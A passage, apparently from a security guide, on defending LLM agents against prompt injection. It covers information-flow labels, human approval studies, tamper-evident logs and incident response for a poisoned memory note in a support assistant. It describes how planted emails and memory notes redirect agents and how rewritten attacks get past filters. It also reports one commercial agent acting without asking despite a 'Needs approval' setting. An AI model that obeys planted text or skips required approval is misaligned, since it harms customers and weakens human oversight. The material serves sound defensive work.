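where h is a token's internal representation, d its length and r its origin. The term b(1, 3), which governs how much the model's own output draws on outside material, is strongly negative. A value of −3, for instance, would multiply the weight of an outside token by e⁻³, or about 0.05, before the model rescales the weights to add up to one. The terms for user text stay near zero. Existing models need two rounds of further training, first to learn what the origins mean and then to resist planted instructions.

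Attack success was close to zero on four sets of indirect prompt injections, including kinds the training hadn't covered, and the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. It also resisted adaptive attackers who had full access to its weights and optimised their attacks against it, which is a tougher test than most of the defences in this section have faced.

Even so, the result is a learned tendency. The model still has to read an outside document to summarise it, so the attention term can weaken the document's influence but can't remove it. Nothing in the design proves that the remaining influence is too small to carry an instruction. The design also only aims to stop outside text from acting as an instruction, so a false price in the document would still appear in the summary. In CaMeL, by contrast, a planted instruction can't add a tool call even if it completely fools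 the quarantined model, because the interpreter has no such call to run.

The two approaches could be combined by running the altered model inside an information-flow system. Companies that use a hosted model can't alter the model themselves, because that requires changing its weights.

### Are the guarantees worth the lost work?

Enforced rules are useful because they work the same way however clever the planted text is, and because an auditor can read them. A filter can miss some attacks, and Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for enforced rules. It tested ten defences with attacks that a language model kept rewriting to get past them. One filter stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28% of the time. Systems that restrict what the agent can do generally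 held up better.

Critics reply that labels spread until the agent can do hardly anything. A single note in the support assistant's memory can cause this. Suppose the notes keep their labels, and one contains a detail about customer A. When customer B writes, the harness loads the note, and the permitted readers become {staff, A} ∩ {staff, B} = {staff}. This prevents the three-session leak described earlier, in which an attacker used the notes to collect other customers' details, but it also prevents any reply to B, even one about opening hours. To avoid this, the company would have to keep each note in a variable until the assistant needed it.

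A harness could instead try to work out which parts of the context influenced an output, and label the output based on those parts. Costa and colleagues mention research on this. They also suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a filter finds nothing wrong with it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. PACE and AGATE avoid some of the spread of labels by looking for copied values, but they miss values that the model has reworded. PACE can recognise a secret in several encodings, but not after it has been paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. None of the systems covered here can reliably track data through a language model's rewording without also restricting unrelated work. For secrets that must not leak, it is safer to block too much than too little.

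Some tasks conflict with the method. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user often asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payment by design because the instruction to pay came from an untrusted file. Costa and colleagues classed 44% of the banking tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 5% of the office tasks as ones where the right actions depend on what the agent reads. But Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, so much of the lost work is also unsafe for an unprotected agent.

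Labels don't help when the agent itself makes a mistake. If a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and it sends him $30 instead, the harness lets the payment through because every input was trusted. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) addresses this with ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to check whether the tool and its arguments follow from the request. It reduced the share of wrong actions that went unnoticed from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another. It is meant to catch mistakes, not attacks, and an attacker might be able to fool the checking model too.

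Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do this. A company with one assistant and five tools is in a much better position to do it than someone with a general-purpose assistant connected to everything they own. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper Willison discusses by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, acknowledges this limit and proposes designs that give up the ability to do arbitrary tasks in exchange for safety.

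That tradeoff is acceptable for the support assistant because, although it acts on requests from strangers, nearly all of those requests fit a short list. The company should apply the integrity rule to refunds and to anything the assistant saves in memory, and the secrecy rule to every reply. It can then count how many of the 300 daily emails fall under "something else". Staff can manage 30, but 150 would mean the list needs more entries, and each new entry gives an attacker one more outcome to choose from.

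## Asking a person, keeping records and reviewing changes

Even with all the limits described so far, the support assistant can still refund an order that arrived intact, because no rule can verify from an email whether a vase is broken. A member of staff might find out by asking for a photo. But people's attention is limited, and most studies of how they handle approval requests have had discouraging results.

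### When to ask

An agent should stop and ask a person before an action that is irreversible, costly or directed at someone outside the organisation. The guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies gives system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, since a hijacked agent could decide not to ask. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person reviews them.

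Whether someone can undo an action often matters more than its size. For example, a company can correct a wrong note in a customer's record, but it can't recall an email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should show whether the action can be undone.

### How often people approve without checking

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier that replaces approval requests in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

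Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode. Still, real users rarely refuse Claude Code's permission requests. They approve 97% of them, though this doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

People did better in two smaller studies. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. A fourth study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested whether 303 participants would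 notice that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

| Study | What people had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | one dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | forbidden requests, half of the total | 45% to 76%, depending on what the request showed |
| Yan, with approval of every action | actions beyond the task, 7 of 18 | 60% |
| *Are You Sure?* | deception by the agent | 8.6% |

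The tasks differ, but people probably check more carefully when bad requests are common. Bad requests are rare in a real mailbox, so the company should expect results closer to those in the first row than to those in the second or third.

Asking people less often does not automatically make them more careful. Some of Yan's participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which requests people saw. A session of 18 actions is also too short to show the fatigue that Anthropic measured.

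### The review of 21 permission systems

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Each system had at least one of these, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions.

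They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These tended either to ask constantly or to leave the decision to a model, with little control for the user:

- The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking under the setting "Needs approval". It created an email draft and explained that it had inferred permission from the request.
- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session. An old session still had its access when the user reopened it.
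- ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser with no permission settings, so it could open Gmail there without the approval that chat mode required.

These products may have changed since then. An operator who relies on human approval should trigger each sensitive action in a test and confirm that the request appears.

Most of the 21 proposals would be a poor fit for the support assistant because they let the person who gives the task influence the permissions. For the support assistant, that person is a customer, who may be the attacker. Michael and Roesner found only one system that accounted for malicious users.

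### What a request must show

Approval requests often give users too little information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

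Even an exact command can hide the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is harmless, so the reviewer can detect the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the request:

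| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from linking them is uncertain, because each version had only 20 reviewers and the 95% interval for that gain includes the possibility of no effect. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests whether or not the facts were linked.

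The harness should fill in the request from its own records. If the model writes it, the request can repeat whatever deceived the model, as happened with the forged tool results described earlier. A refund request for the support assistant could look like this:

| Detail | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Action | refund $180 to the original card | the proposed tool call |
| Order | 1041, delivered 3 June | billing system and courier |
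| Reason | arrived broken | customer's email, unconfirmed |
| Earlier refunds | two in the last 90 days | billing system |
| Can staff undo it? | only until the payment settles | payment service |

The approval should cover exactly this call. If the amount or the order changes afterwards, the harness has to ask again.

### The load on the support company

If staff approve every reply, 300 requests a day take 2 hours 46 minutes at Hossain and colleagues' median of 33.2 seconds each. That is a low estimate, because the reviewer also has to read the customer's email. At 90 seconds each, the work takes seven and a half hours a day, and the assistant saves staff little more than typing.

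If staff approve only refunds, the load falls to less than seven minutes a day. Genuine refunds total about $600 a day, or 12 requests at an average of $50.

Approving every reply may also catch a smaller share of attacks. If a reviewer caught 17% of bad requests among the first 50 and 5% among the other 250, the average would be (50 × 17% + 250 × 5%) / 300 = 7%. A reviewer with only twelve requests would stay within the first 50, where people caught 17%. These rates are for shell commands, so they are only a rough guide to emails. Still, neither rate is high enough to replace the cap on refunds or the limits on what the assistant can read.

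If staff approve only refunds, they don't read the assistant's replies. Despite the limits on recipients and records, an attacker could still get the assistant to make a false promise, or plant a note that distorts later replies. Each day, staff could read ten randomly chosen replies that the assistant has already sent. If a planted note spoiled 5% of replies, staff would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one spoiled reply on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. They would probably miss a single bad reply, which has only a 3% chance of being among the ten.

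The company should therefore require approval for refunds and review a sample of the replies. An automatic check could also screen the replies and pass doubtful ones to staff, though it would have the weaknesses of any filter.

### What a record must hold

When an approval or a limit fails, staff need to trace what happened. For each step, the harness should record:

| Part of the record | Example for one refund |
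|---|---|
| Assembled context | the exact text the model received, with the model's version and settings |
| Origin of each item | the email's message ID, the article's version, the session that wrote each memory note |
| Tool call | the tool, its arguments, the result and the time |
| Authority used | the account, the token's scopes and the person who approved |
| Policy decision | the rule's version, the values it checked and the outcome |

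ASD's ACSC warns that such logs grow large and repetitive. The harness can keep them smaller by storing each text once and referring to it by its hash. It then stores the system prompt once instead of 300 times a day.

The agent should have no write access to the log, or a hijacked agent could erase the evidence. Someone who manages the log could still edit it, which a hash chain makes detectable. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

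hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Changing an old entry changes every later hash, but anyone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate the chain, so the company also has to store the latest hash somewhere else. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, found no reports of this kind of protection in the tracing systems it compared.

A complete record also contains customers' details and perhaps passwords, which makes it a target. The company should restrict who can read it and delete the text after a fixed period. If the company stores the text separately and puts only a hash in the log, it can delete the text without breaking the hash chain, but it can no longer replay those sessions.

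### What a record cannot establish

A record shows what the model read and what it did next, but not that one caused the other. Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways of obtaining a link between two items in a record:

- The harness can log it as it happens, such as "email 88 entered the context at step 2".
- A person or a model can infer it later, such as "email 88 caused the refund".
- The agent can declare it, such as "I refunded the order because the parcel was lost".

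A declared link, which the model states in its written reasoning, is the weakest kind because that reasoning is itself model output and may cite a passage the model didn't use or omit one it did. More detailed logging doesn't establish causation either, because causation depends on what would have happened otherwise. Wang and colleagues would therefore log each step and spend the rest of the budget on making it possible to replay a session with something changed.

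To test whether email 88 caused the refund, staff could run the session 20 times with the email's suspicious passage and 20 times without it, using dummy tools so that no money moves. If the model proposed the refund 18 times with the passage and once without, the passage almost certainly caused the difference. The test can miss a cause if a memory note contains the same refund request, because removing either text alone changes nothing. The test also requires the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

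Staff can often respond without determining the cause. To find the sessions an attack might have affected, they only need to know which ones read the planted text.

### When to review the system again

Approvals and tests apply to the system as it was at the time. These changes should prompt a new review:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| New tool | every path to it from untrusted text, and any new exit channel |
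| New source | who can write to it, and the role and scope of its text |
| Changed skill | the differences from the approved version, including scripts and addresses |
| Model update | resistance to attacks, and performance on ordinary emails |
| Widened permission | the largest possible loss, and any rule that relied on the old limit |

Another harmful tool would add three paths to the assistant's remaining six, and another source would add two. The reviewer needs to trace only the new paths, unless the change also affects an existing limit.

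Vendors can make such changes too. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had fixed another setting. A team that relied on a person approving each command would lose that control if it missed the announcement. Users can also widen permissions without a formal decision by clicking "always allow". Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands.

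The harness can pin the system prompt, tool descriptions, permissions and model name by hash, just as it pins the skill. The hashes won't reveal a change that a vendor makes to a model without renaming it, but running a small, fixed set of tests every week might. ASD's ACSC also recommends regularly auditing changes to identities and privileges, and widening an agent's access in stages so that the operator can reverse a step that goes badly.

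### Responding to a compromise

Research has concentrated on preventing attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the literature it reviewed, of which 14 corrected a compromised state and two concerned recovery. Companies can start from the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), which contains playbooks for prompt injection, memory injection and poisoned retrieval.

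Suppose the support company had kept a free-text memory file and had not yet required approval for refunds. On Monday morning, an email leads the assistant to save a note that loosens the refund rules. Staff notice on Thursday evening, after 1,200 sessions.

Staff first revoke the assistant's credentials for email, customer records and payments, and stop the queue of waiting messages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* puts this step first because it limits the damage before anyone knows the cause. Staff also replace any password or key the assistant could have read. In the meantime, they have to answer the mail themselves.

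**2. Inspect and clear memory.** Before changing anything, they copy the memory file, logs, prompts, and skill and tool descriptions as evidence. They use the record of origins to trace the bad note to Monday's email. Restoring Sunday's memory file is quick but loses four days of useful notes, while deleting only the bad note risks missing others derived from it. The safer choice is to restore the old file and add back notes that staff have checked. They must also remove the email from the mailbox the assistant searches, or the assistant could read it again. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends disabling tools or making them read-only during containment, which would also stop the assistant from saving a new note.

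**3. Find other sessions that read the same content.** Staff list every session that read the email or the note, then add anything those sessions wrote to memory or the knowledge base. They repeat this for each added item until nothing new turns up. All 1,200 sessions loaded the note, but at 12 refunds a day only about 48 led to a payment. Staff check those first, then search the replies for promises about refunds. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a rollback is only as complete as the list of affected items. If the harness didn't record which notes each session loaded, staff would have to treat every session since Monday as affected.

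**4. Reverse actions.** A person checks each refund against the proper rules, since many of the 48 will be genuine. The payment service may be able to cancel recent improper ones, and the company can ask for the rest back. It can correct false promises by email, although it may have to honour some. It can't retrieve leaked data, so it has to tell the affected customers and, where the law requires, the regulator.

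The assistant can then restart with new credentials and without the free-text memory. Dehghantanha advises turning the incident into a permanent test and rehearsing the response. To rehearse, the company could plant a harmless marker in the memory file and time how long staff take to find every session that loaded it.
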